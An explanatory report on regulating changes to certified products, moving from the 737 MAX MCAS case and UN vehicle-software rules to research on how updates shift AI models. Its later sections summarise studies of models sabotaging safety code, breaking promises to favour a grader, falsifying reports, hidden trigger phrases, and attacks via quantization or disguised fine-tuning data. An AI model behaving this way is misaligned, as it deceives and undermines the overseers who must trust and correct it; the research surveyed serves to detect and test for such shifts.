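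Under Section 21.19, which covers the largest changes, a manufacturer needs a new type certificate if the change in design, power, thrust or weight is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate compliance almost from scratch. The US aerospace trade group AIA (2022) lists the four resulting classes, which the table shows with their consequences.

| Class | Test | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
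| Minor | No appreciable effect on airworthiness | Approval by an agreed method |
| Major, not significant | Some effect, but the configuration, construction and certification assumptions still hold | Older standards allowed |
| Major, significant | One of those three no longer holds | Current standards for the change and affected areas, with exceptions |
| Major, substantial | Needs a nearly complete new investigation | New type certificate |

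The FAA introduced the present system in 2000 because small approved changes had accumulated until some aircraft differed greatly from the originals, according to the FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013). The 2000 wording required the whole "changed product" to comply. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2012) narrowed this to the change and the areas it affects, which the agency said it had always intended.

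The 737 MAX was certified to standards dating from the first 737's certification in 1967, from Boeing's application in 2012 and from the years between. About 40 regulations had listed exceptions, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The FAA had convened this panel, with members from NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, after two MAX aircraft crashed. One exception let Boeing keep most of an older system for alerting the crew. Boeing argued that new alerts might confuse pilots used to the previous 737, but some airlines bought the MAX as their first 737, and some pilots flew it without having flown an earlier model.

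### Which software tests to repeat

Manufacturers rarely repeat every test after changing an aircraft's software. The FAA accepts the industry standard DO-178C as a way to show that airborne software is fit for approval. Its *AC 20-115D* explains how to apply the standard when manufacturers modify software that the agency approved under earlier editions. The standard requires the most evidence for software whose failure could be catastrophic.

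It also requires traceability, meaning records that link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. In a change impact analysis, engineers follow these links outwards from the edited code. They also check which other functions use the edited code's results, how long it takes to run and how much memory it needs. By 2003, the FAA was teaching its staff to use this analysis to separate major from minor software changes, in a course called *Software Change Impact Analysis Policy*.

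Suppose a fuel gauge takes a reading every 10 seconds and displays the average of the last three, to smooth out the effect of fuel sloshing in the tank. An engineer changes it to average the last 13. If fuel is falling steadily, an average of $n$ readings lags behind the true level by $(n-1)/2$ intervals, so the delay grows from 10 seconds to 60. The low-fuel warning uses this average, so it now comes 50 seconds later, even though its own code hasn't changed. The engineer has to retest the warning as well as the smoothing.

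ARP4754B, the current edition of a standard for developing whole aircraft systems, requires engineers to label each element as modified, affected, new, or unmodified and unaffected, according to Jama Software's *ARP4754B Explained*. In this example, the smoothing code is modified and the warning is affected. Cabin pressure control doesn't use the fuel reading, so it would be unmodified and unaffected, and its old test results should still count.

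However, the fuel and cabin pressure programs might share a processor. If the longer average took too much computing time, it could delay the pressure control without passing it any data. Partitioning prevents this by having the operating system and hardware give each program its own memory and a fixed share of processor time, and stop it from using any other program's. The engineers' evidence that the partition works must be at least as strong as their evidence for the most critical program it protects. Even a perfect partition doesn't stop one program from sending another a wrong value through a permitted channel.

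The logic of partial retesting fits in one line. If $D(t)$ is the set of parts on which the result of test $t$ depends, and $A$ is the set of parts that a change alters or affects, the old result still stands when

$$D(t)\cap A=\varnothing,$$

that is, when the two sets have nothing in common. This is legitimate only if both sets are complete, so engineers must be able to trace a change's effects and keep them within known limits. It is doubtful whether anyone can do that for the weights of a trained model.

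### How MCAS grew

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines, and without additional software the aircraft might not have met the handling rules for certain steep, high-speed turns. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. At first, MCAS could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees, and only in conditions that airliners rarely encounter.

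In test flights, pilots found that the MAX also handled badly near a stall at lower speeds. On 30 March 2016, Boeing's managers approved an extension of MCAS to cover this, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*. The new version could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times as far as before, and could act in ordinary flight. This took a modest software edit, which added low-speed values to a table of numbers.

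Two MAX aircraft crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, MCAS received a false reading from a sensor that measures the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air, and repeatedly pushed the nose down.

The larger limit changed what kept the aircraft safe if MCAS activated by mistake. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, and Boeing assumed a pilot would respond within four seconds.

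| | Original limit | Limit after March 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Most that one activation could move the stabilizer | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |
| Time to reach the limit | 2.2 seconds | 9.3 seconds |
| Movement after four seconds | 0.6 degrees | 1.1 degrees |

Under the original limit, MCAS would have stopped by itself before the pilot was expected to react. Under the new limit, a slow response could more than double the movement, so safety depended much more on the four-second assumption. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the FAA guidance behind that assumption. The guidance was for test pilots, who know which fault is coming. In a NASA study, airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event.

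Boeing did not redo several analyses that the extension had put in doubt. The panel's findings can be set out like this:

| Analysis | What Boeing did | Its reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Safety assessment of MCAS | Stopped at Revision C of the software requirements; the FAA certified Revision E | High speed was the critical case |
| Effects of a failed angle sensor | Did not update the analysis for MCAS | It already rated the worst combination of failures as catastrophic |
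| Repeated activation | Rated it no worse than a single one | Pilots would correct the stabilizer each time |
| Pilots' workload with a faulty sensor | Never fully assessed it with MCAS | The assumptions came from earlier aircraft |

Boeing had examined the loss of one angle sensor combined with a false reading from the other. That combination was already rated catastrophic, the worst rating, so adding MCAS seemed to make no difference. But MCAS used only one sensor at a time, so it could now be set off by a single false reading, which is much more likely than the double failure. Boeing analysed only the worst case and overlooked a lesser failure that had become far more dangerous.

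The sensor also fell outside the changed product rule. Boeing had kept it from the previous 737, and MCAS used its readings without altering how it worked, so the sensor was neither part of the change nor an area the change affected. The change impact analysis of the fuel gauge would have missed an equivalent problem if the engineer had listed everything that used the smoothed value but hadn't checked what happened when the original reading was wrong.

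Reusing the name probably made matters worse. Boeing's engineers didn't regard MCAS as novel, partly because a military tanker already had a system called MCAS. But the tanker's version was different, according to the House Transportation Committee. It used at least two sensors, had limited power and could act only once per activation, and pilots could override it by pulling back on the controls.

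### Who knew about the change

Boeing described MCAS to the FAA as a small modification to an existing system. At a technical briefing in May 2012, MCAS took up two lines in 482 slides, according to Insurance Journal (2020). After Boeing widened the system's operating range in 2016, it did not send the FAA updated documents on the change, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020). Boeing replied that it had told the FAA about the wider range many times, and that FAA staff had seen it during test flights.

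Both accounts can be true, because FAA test pilots knew about the extension in the summer of 2016 but the agency's certification engineers apparently did not. The Columbian quotes the transport department's inspector general as saying that the FAA "relies on the manufacturer to identify which changes from previous aircraft models are significant". Boeing didn't identify MCAS as significant, so the FAA didn't concentrate on it.

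The FAA had also delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. Delegation is normal in aviation, and the FAA couldn't check everything itself. But it had delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks in 2013, and 79 of 91 by November 2016. It had originally kept the right to approve the stabilizer's safety analysis, which covered MCAS, but delegated that too in December 2016, nine months after the extension.

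The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer MCAS design. NRC staff, by contrast, doubted that a licence review would have exposed the faulty flow calculations at San Onofre. The panel's view is more convincing, though it was also formed in hindsight. A reviewer at San Onofre would have had to question a difficult calculation, while a reviewer of MCAS needed to know only that it used one sensor and could repeatedly move the stabilizer by 2.5 degrees.

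### What changed after the crashes

The panel concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rules for deciding which standards applied. In its view, the changed product rule worked for separate changes but not for their cumulative effects, interactions between systems or the demands on pilots. It recommended assuming that a change affects the whole aircraft until someone shows otherwise. It also recommended extending the analysis to "areas affecting a change", which would have included the angle sensor.

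The first could be expensive, since the rule is meant to avoid certifying the whole aircraft again. The panel's answer was to make the depth of each assessment proportional to the change's effect on the aircraft. This is sensible but somewhat circular, because someone has to estimate the effect before deciding how carefully to look for it. For MCAS, Boeing estimated that the low-speed extension mattered less than the original high-speed version.

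Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can operate critical controls without a command from the crew. This covers MCAS, and manufacturers must now disclose such systems even if they do not consider them novel. The act also required the FAA to reconsider the changed product rule. The FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) describes another law, which restricts the operation of MAX aircraft that lack certain safety improvements.

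The FAA has been slow to update the changed product rule. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General recommended updating it to deal with new technology in old designs, and still listed that recommendation as open in June 2026. Broderick reported in *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update* that the FAA aimed to finish by the end of 2025. In August 2026, the rule still covered only "the change and areas affected by the change".

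In July 2026, an FAA advisory committee, the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee, published its latest proposals. Its *Addendum to Final Report* (2026) recommends a standard, repeated procedure for finding affected areas and clearer definitions of the main terms. It also recommends comparing the finished product with a "reference type design" to decide whether an aircraft needs a new certificate. If that reference stays fixed, a manufacturer could no longer avoid a new certificate by making many modest changes, each compared only with the version before it.

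Another proposal might weaken the rule. When the FAA decides whether a change is significant, it now considers how far safety standards have moved since the original certificate. The committee would remove that factor and base the decision only on the design. This would be simpler, but the decision would no longer account for how outdated the design's standards had become.

The FAA has changed its practice faster than it has changed the rule. Before approving the MAX-7, it carried out or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors. This is roughly the scrutiny MCAS didn't get, but the review took almost ten years and would be hard to repeat for every new version.

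### Cars that change overnight

A carmaker can send new software to a million cars in one night, so regulators can't spend years reviewing each update. UN Regulation 156, in force since January 2021, deals with this partly by having authorities approve the manufacturer's process for updating software. It applies in countries that use type approval, where an authority must approve a vehicle model before anyone can sell it. The European Union has required it for all new cars since July 2024.

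The manufacturer must first have a software update management system, a set of procedures for identifying, assessing, testing, delivering and recording updates. An authority or its technical service audits these procedures and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. The manufacturer must then show that the vehicle can receive updates safely. For example, the car must restore the old software or go into a safe state if an update fails, and the driver must be told what the update changes.

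Before each release, the manufacturer works out whether the update affects the type approval. It has to consider whether:

- any entry in the documents behind the approval would need to change
- the original test results no longer cover the updated vehicle
- a change to the vehicle's functions would affect its approval

If an update lets a lane-keeping system turn the wheel harder, the original steering tests no longer cover the car because they used the lower force. The manufacturer must apply to the authority for an extension of the approval or a new approval before releasing the update. If the update only changed the map's colours, the manufacturer could record its reasons and release it. The manufacturer must also check whether the update affects other systems needed for safe driving, including ones that no approval covers.

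The software identification number, or RXSWIN, lets an inspector see which approval a car's software falls under. The "X" stands for the number of a UN regulation, so software relevant to steering, which Regulation 79 covers, has an R79SWIN. The manufacturer must keep a list of the exact software versions behind each number, with data such as hashes for checking them. An inspector can read the number from the car and compare the software with the list.

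The RXSWIN has to change only if an update leads to an extended or new approval. Two cars with the same R79SWIN may therefore run different versions of the steering software, if the manufacturer decided that the difference didn't matter for approval. OpenAI's old system fingerprint was supposed to change with the technical configuration, whereas an RXSWIN shows whether the same approval still applies. That is more useful to an inspector, but only if the manufacturer was right about which updates affect approval.

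Regulation 156 therefore relies on the manufacturer to recognise which changes matter, as the FAA relied on Boeing. Auditors can establish that a carmaker has a procedure for finding affected systems and can sample its past decisions, but they can't show that its next decision will be correct. The MCAS extension would be hard to classify correctly under such a procedure, because Boeing had reasons for each analysis it didn't redo.

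### Automated driving

Automated driving makes the second of the three questions much harder, because tests cover only a tiny part of what a car may meet on the road. An update to a trained network that recognises pedestrians could improve results at night and worsen them in snow, and a tester may not know to check snow. UN Regulation 157, on systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's attention, uses a software identification number in the same way as the steering rules. UN negotiators drafted a broader regulation on automated driving systems for adoption in 2026. It combines tests with a safety case, an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, and monitoring of vehicles in service, which provides further evidence after approval.

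The United States has no type approval for cars. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the federal regulator can order a recall if it finds a safety defect. A software recall often means another update. In December 2025 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, recalled the software in more than 3,000 vehicles because some had driven past stopped school buses. The company had already released an update in November that was meant to fix this. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported that its bus cameras had recorded Waymo's cars passing stopped buses even after that update.

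## Judging how far a small change moves a trained model

The engineer who changed the smoothing in the fuel gauge could skip the cabin pressure tests because traceability records listed everything that used the fuel reading. Nobody can write such a list for a behaviour stored in billions of weights, so developers have to test how far an update's effects reach. Researchers have run many such experiments since 2023.

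### Harmless data and lost refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, put 330 harmful requests to two chat models before and after fine-tuning them. The table gives the share of requests that got an answer GPT-4 judged fully harmful.

| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7B-Chat, before and after |
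|---|---|---|
| Ten harmful examples | 1.8%, 88.8% | 0.3%, 50.0% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 5.5%, 31.8% | 0.3%, 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 4.5%, 33.8% | 0.6%, 18.8% |

The starting rates differ slightly because each dataset came with its own system prompt. Training on the harmful examples increased compliance the most, but a filter can catch those examples. Alpaca and Dolly consist of everyday tasks such as summarising a text, yet training on them made GPT-3.5 Turbo six to eight times as likely to comply with harmful requests.

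Both models are obsolete, but the same effect appears in later ones. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, substantially weakened their safety, though less than harmful data did. It also describes a training method that preserves much more of the models' refusal behaviour while still teaching them the maths.

Some harmless training examples weaken a model's safety much more than others. In *What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024), He and colleagues selected the harmless examples that most resembled harmful data, judging by the model's internal activity or by the weight changes each example would cause. After fine-tuning on 100 of them, Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with more than 70% of harmful requests, compared with under 20% after training on randomly chosen data. Many of the selected examples were lists or maths problems,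 which a human reviewer would have no reason to question.

Researchers have several explanations for why fine-tuning on helpful answers can weaken a model's refusals, and all of them could be partly right. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews findings that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer and a small part of the weights. An answer's opening, such as "I can't" or "Sure", usually indicates whether it will end as a refusal. Fine-tuning on thousands of helpful answers makes helpful openings more likely in general, and some of that increase carries over to harmful requests.

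The model may still detect harmful requests after it has stopped refusing them. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found this in models that take speech as input. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that harmless training disrupts the mechanism that turns detection into refusal, which would explain why developers can often restore lost refusals with little effort.

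These patterns give a developer some idea of what to retest. Suppose that Letters refuses to draft anything about morphine, so its maker fine-tunes it on 500 proper morphine letters, each answering a request it would have refused. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) examines when training a model to answer harmless requests it wrongly refuses also makes it more willing to answer harmful ones. The maker can't tell from reading the 500 letters whether this has happened to Letters, but can see that refusals about other controlled drugs should be retested first.

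Reading the data helps even less when the person supplying it is hostile. *Safety Offset Learning* describes one attack that encodes harmful requests so that each example looks innocent. In another attack, NOICE, every request is harmless and every answer first refuses and then complies.

### Emergent misalignment

A developer who fine-tunes a model would probably think to retest its refusals, but in *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found side effects that few people would have thought to test for. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a programming request with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaw. Then they asked it open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some answers praised dictators, gave dangerous advice or argued that AI should enslave people.

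The table combines their results with later ones. Betley and colleagues extended the work to GPT-4.1 in a 2026 article, and Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) used other kinds of data in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Insecure code | 20% |
| GPT-4o | Secure code, as a control | Almost none |
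| GPT-4o | The same insecure code, requested for a security class, as a control | Almost none |
| GPT-4.1 | Insecure code | Up to 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Insecure code | About 5% |
| Qwen2.5 models | Bad medical, financial or sports advice | Up to 40% |

The security-class control kept the assistant's code identical and changed only the wording of the requests. A change record with the entry "6,000 examples of insecure code" would fit both datasets, though only one produced a broadly misaligned model. The rates also depend heavily on the questions. GPT-4o's rate was 20% on eight questions that the researchers selected and 6% on a wider set that they had fixed in advance.

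Betley and colleagues also trained a version to write insecure code only when a certain phrase appeared in the prompt. About half of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned when the prompt included the phrase, but almost none were when it didn't. A developer who didn't know the phrase would therefore have passed the model.

The size of a change does not predict how far it moves the model either. Turner and colleagues produced the effect with a single rank-1 adapter. For a table of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, such an adapter has only 8,192 numbers, one for every 2,048 weights in the table.

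Most of GPT-4o's answers were not misaligned, even on the selected questions, so the most quoted answers make the damage look worse than it was. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) confirm that the damage is uneven. They could predict how well aligned an answer would be after the narrow fine-tuning from the internal activity that the question produced beforehand. A developer could in principle use this to choose test questions before training starts. The researchers also tried different learning schedules, but found none that taught the model the narrow task equally well and left it much better aligned.

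Developers can reverse the effect, at least as far as tests can measure. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI restored a misaligned model's good behaviour by fine-tuning it on a few hundred harmless examples. Since harmless data can weaken refusals in one model and repair misalignment in another, the result of fine-tuning depends on the starting model as well as the data.

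### More reinforcement learning

The fine-tuning experiments used short runs on fixed data. Reinforcement learning can go on for much longer, and the model may learn to seek high scores from whatever grades its answers. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured this tendency in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one training run, which aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

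Ordinary tests can't measure the tendency well. If the grader rewards honesty and the developer wants honesty, a model that follows the grader and one that follows the developer give the same answers. Højmark and colleagues therefore made the two disagree. They generated thousands of documents, such as invented news articles and internal memos, which described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The measure is the difference in behaviour between the copies:

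$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{leadership wants not-}f) - R(\text{grader wants not-}f,\ \text{leadership wants } f),$$

where $R$ is how often the model does $f$. A model that ignores both would have a gap near zero, and one that obeys leadership would have a negative gap.

In one test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but then can't finish the task without it. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke the promise.

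| Checkpoint | Documents describe a grader that rewards completion | Documents describe a grader that rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

If a developer had compared the two checkpoints only when the model believed that the grader rewards honesty, they would have seen broken promises fall from 24% to 9% and taken the extra training for a safety improvement. The regression test would have been accurate for that setting but badly misleading about the other.

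*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the work, reports the same pattern in a test where the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports. The model's tendency to side with the grader also rose over the run on average across 14 evaluations of neutral coding-style choices, though the trend was stronger in some than in others.

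The method gave sensible results on models whose loyalties the researchers already knew. For example, training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average gap from 33 to 86 points. However, these are unfinished versions of a 2025 model, and safety training might have narrowed the gap. Højmark and colleagues doubt that this training would be enough, because a model that correctly predicts what the safety grader rewards will also score well.

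One part of their result suggests that the effects of a change can stay contained. When they set users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law against one another, with no grader involved, the gaps stayed small and changed comparatively little. Training had shifted one disposition a long way and left related ones roughly where they were. But nobody could have predicted from a list of the coding tasks which disposition would move.

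### Rounding the weights

Quantization adds no new data, and judged by overall scores it is often harmless. Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024) found in *Decoding Compressed Trust* that models quantized to four bits largely kept the trustworthiness of the originals, but that going down to three bits seriously harmed it.

But a model's score can stay the same while its answers change. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), Dutta, Krishnan and colleagues call these changes "flips". Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 dosage questions right. After quantization, 40 right answers become wrong and 40 wrong ones become right. The score is still 80%, but 80 answers have changed, and any safety claim that the model correctly answers one of the 40 newly missed questions is now false.

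Rounding can also erase small changes that a developer made on purpose. If a four-bit format stores values 0.01 apart and safety training moves a weight from 0.0312 to 0.0328, both values round to 0.03 and the adjustment disappears. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) tested this on models trained to forget certain material. Models trained with methods meant to preserve their other abilities retained an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83% after four-bit quantization.

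An attacker can exploit the same gap between precisions. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024) first trained a model to misbehave and worked out how far each weight could move without changing its rounded value. They then trained the full-precision model to behave well while keeping every weight within those limits. The published model would appear safe when tested, but quantizing it would restore the bad behavior. A safety result at one precision is therefore weak evidence about another, particularly when the weights come from a stranger.

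### Editing the prompt

Trivial edits to a system prompt can have large effects, even though reviewers can read the prompt and spot contradictions and missing instructions more easily than in a file of weights. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts, such as spacing and separators, and found that Llama-2-13B's accuracy on one task differed by as much as 76 percentage points. Newer models are probably less sensitive to such edits, but weeks of testing at Anthropic did not reveal the harm done by the length limits in Claude Code's prompt.

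The effect of a prompt can also depend on how the model was trained. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024), Lyu, Zhao and colleagues recommend leaving the safety prompt out during fine-tuning and adding it at deployment, because this preserved refusals better than using the same prompt at both stages. A reviewer who assessed the prompt and the training data separately would be unlikely to predict this difference.

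The prompt can affect what a model learns from bad behaviour. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) taught a model ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic. As the model learned to cheat, it became misaligned in other ways, and in one test it tried to sabotage code for safety research 12% of the time. Adding a line during training to tell the model that cheating was acceptable there cut the broader misalignment by 75% to 90%, even though the model kept cheating. Højmark and colleagues caution that this remedy is partial and can have undesirable side effects.

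### Changing the scaffolding

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, runs models in two kinds of scaffolding. The standard one lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted one also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations.

In November 2026, ARC Prize listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100% on these games. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this score came from the adapted setup and that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 70.3% on the standard one. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% on the standard setup in September. Changing the model therefore added 7.6 points on the standard setup, while changing the scaffolding around the new model added almost 30.

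ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also shows how the scaffolding interacts with the setting for how much the model reasons.

| Reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra | Standard scaffolding | Adapted scaffolding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The reasoning setting changed the score by 45 points in the standard scaffolding, where "low" did worse than no reasoning, but it hardly mattered in the adapted scaffolding. An evaluator who tested the setting in one scaffolding would learn little about its effect in the other.

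The cause of such a difference can sometimes be traced, however. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two faults that staff found when they examined GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts at the games, after it had done poorly. The standard scaffolding discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, and it dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Fixing both raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with the model unchanged. Claude Code's loss of earlier reasoning in March 2026 was a similar fault. An engineer can find such faults by reading code and logs, which isn't possible for a change in the weights. In both cases, though, somebody looked only after performance had been disappointing.

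These scores measure ability at games, which isn't dangerous, but many safety cases depend on the claim that a model can't do something dangerous. If a developer tested that claim with the simpler scaffolding, it could turn out to be false after an update that changed none of the model's weights.

### Comparing two versions from the inside

All these experiments compare outputs, so they can reveal only the differences that somebody thought to test for. Model diffing compares the internals of two versions. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers run the same text through both versions and look for differences in the activations.

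One tool for this is the crosscoder, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2024. It is a small network that learns to describe both models' activations with one shared list of features, where a feature is a pattern that tends to correspond to something recognisable, such as French text or a refusal. For each piece of text,

$$a_{\text{old}} \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i^{\text{old}}, \qquad a_{\text{new}} \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i^{\text{new}},$$

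where $f_i$ is how strongly feature $i$ is present, and $d_i^{\text{old}}$ and $d_i^{\text{new}}$ are the patterns that represent it in each model. If $d_i^{\text{old}}$ is close to zero and $d_i^{\text{new}}$ isn't, the update seems to have created the feature. Researchers then read the passages where it is strongest to work out what it stands for.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, used crosscoders to compare Gemma 2 2B before and after its chat training. They found new features for false information and personal questions, and several for different reasons for refusing. They also found that crosscoders trained the original way often labelled features as new when the model already had them before chat training, so an auditor relying on those labels would have wasted time investigating changes that never happened.

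Diffing has been most useful for studying emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues compared models before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, and found that a feature they associate with toxic characters had become more active. Strengthening it made a normal model misaligned, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. The feature could also predict which fine-tuned models would turn out misaligned, so a developer can check it after any update, whatever the training data were about.

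A simpler comparison can reveal what a model was trained on. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues averaged the difference in activations between the original and fine-tuned models over the first few tokens of random text. When they amplified that difference and added it back into the fine-tuned model, the model wrote text resembling its fine-tuning data. This could help someone who has both sets of weights but no reliable training record. However, mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data largely removed the trace. Commercial updates usually mix many kinds of data, so the method is likely to work worst on the updates that developers most need to check.

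Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the long-term aim of Anthropic's interpretability team had been to break models down into understandable parts and explain how the parts work together. A complete account has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work likely to help safety within 6 to 18 months. This work includes investigating the causes of particular incidents and monitoring models' activations. Tools that translate internal activity into text already support monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

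Lindsey also gives a reason to keep working on them. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a reviewer who compares the written reasoning of two versions may see less of what has changed.

Diffing can't supply the complete list of affected parts that change impact analysis requires, because it finds only differences that the tool can detect and a researcher can interpret. A diff showing that a feature linked to deception has grown gives the developer good reason to stop, but an empty diff may have missed something. Customers of a hosted model can't use diffing at all because they don't have the weights.

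### What analysis can settle

Reviewers can expose almost any kind of bad change by reading it and tracing its effects. But they can show that a change is safe this way only if they can list the links its effects follow, and nobody can currently do that for the links inside a trained model. The table sorts common changes by whether those links can be listed.

| Change | What a developer can settle by analysis | What needs testing |
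|---|---|---|
| Code outside the model, such as the check on who may send a letter | Nearly all of it, with ordinary change impact analysis | The affected code |
| Moving identical weights to another server | That the weights match, by hash | Whether the new server runs them correctly |
| Lower precision | How far each weight moved | Refusals, removed knowledge and individual high-risk answers |
| System prompt | Contradictions and missing instructions | Any claim about what the model writes |
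| Scaffolding | New tools and permissions, and information that the software discards | What the model can now accomplish |
| Fine-tuning | Warning signs in the data | Refusals, and behaviour unrelated to the training task |
| More reinforcement learning | Obvious flaws in the scoring rule | Behaviour when the grader and the developer want different things |

Suppose the next release of Letters has a new page layout, weights stored in four bits, and training on the 500 morphine letters. If the layout code never touches the model's input, the maker can confirm this by tracing the code and approve the layout without testing the model. It has to test the other two changes, and it should test them together as well as separately. The morphine training might have changed some weights so little that rounding them to four bits undoes its effect, or the rounding might remove refusals that survived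 the training.

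## Deciding when a frontier AI model must be assessed again

The maker of Letters can decide which changes to test. Developers of frontier models (the most capable models of their time) have published policies on when they will reassess a model for catastrophic risks, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Laws in the European Union and California have added requirements. Under nearly all of these policies and laws, the developer judges whether a change is big enough to require reassessment.

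### From compute to capability

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists concrete timelines for evaluation among the elements these policies share. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind first tied those timelines to effective compute, meaning the computing power used in training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. All three later moved to other triggers.

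| Developer | First trigger | Later trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: every fourfold increase in effective compute, or every three months | 2026: a Risk Report every three to six months, and a separate analysis of any significantly more capable model |
| OpenAI | 2023: every twofold increase, or a major algorithmic breakthrough | 2025: any deployment that could plausibly reach a danger threshold not covered by existing safeguards |
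| Google DeepMind | 2024: every sixfold increase, or every three months of fine-tuning progress | 2025: the first external release, then any version with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains an example that helps to compare the old triggers. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, effective compute grows ninefold. A $k$-fold increase then takes

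$$12 \times \frac{\ln k}{\ln 9}\ \text{months},$$

which is 3.8 months for OpenAI's twofold trigger, 7.6 for Anthropic's fourfold one and 9.8 for Google DeepMind's sixfold one.

Anyone with the training records can check a trigger based on training compute, but it misses changes that use little compute, such as a new tool or a short fine-tuning run. A trigger based on capability is closer to what people are worried about. However, a developer has to test a model to learn how capable it is, so the developer needs a quick set of tests to decide whether to run the full set.

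Anthropic's Risk Reports cover every model it has publicly deployed and some that it uses only internally. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis if it deploys a model "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed publicly. This analysis can appear in the system card, a document on a model's tests and safeguards that Anthropic publishes with each release. Anthropic's policy does not define "significantly" with a number.

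The baseline for comparison can therefore move with each update, as it does under 10 CFR 50.59. Suppose each new version gains 4 points on some index of ability and Anthropic would call 10 points significant. The third update would need a separate analysis if it were compared with the first version, because it has gained 12 points, but no update would need one if each were compared only with its predecessor. This does little harm if every system card is thorough, but after a series of thin ones, a model could differ greatly from the version that was last fully assessed.

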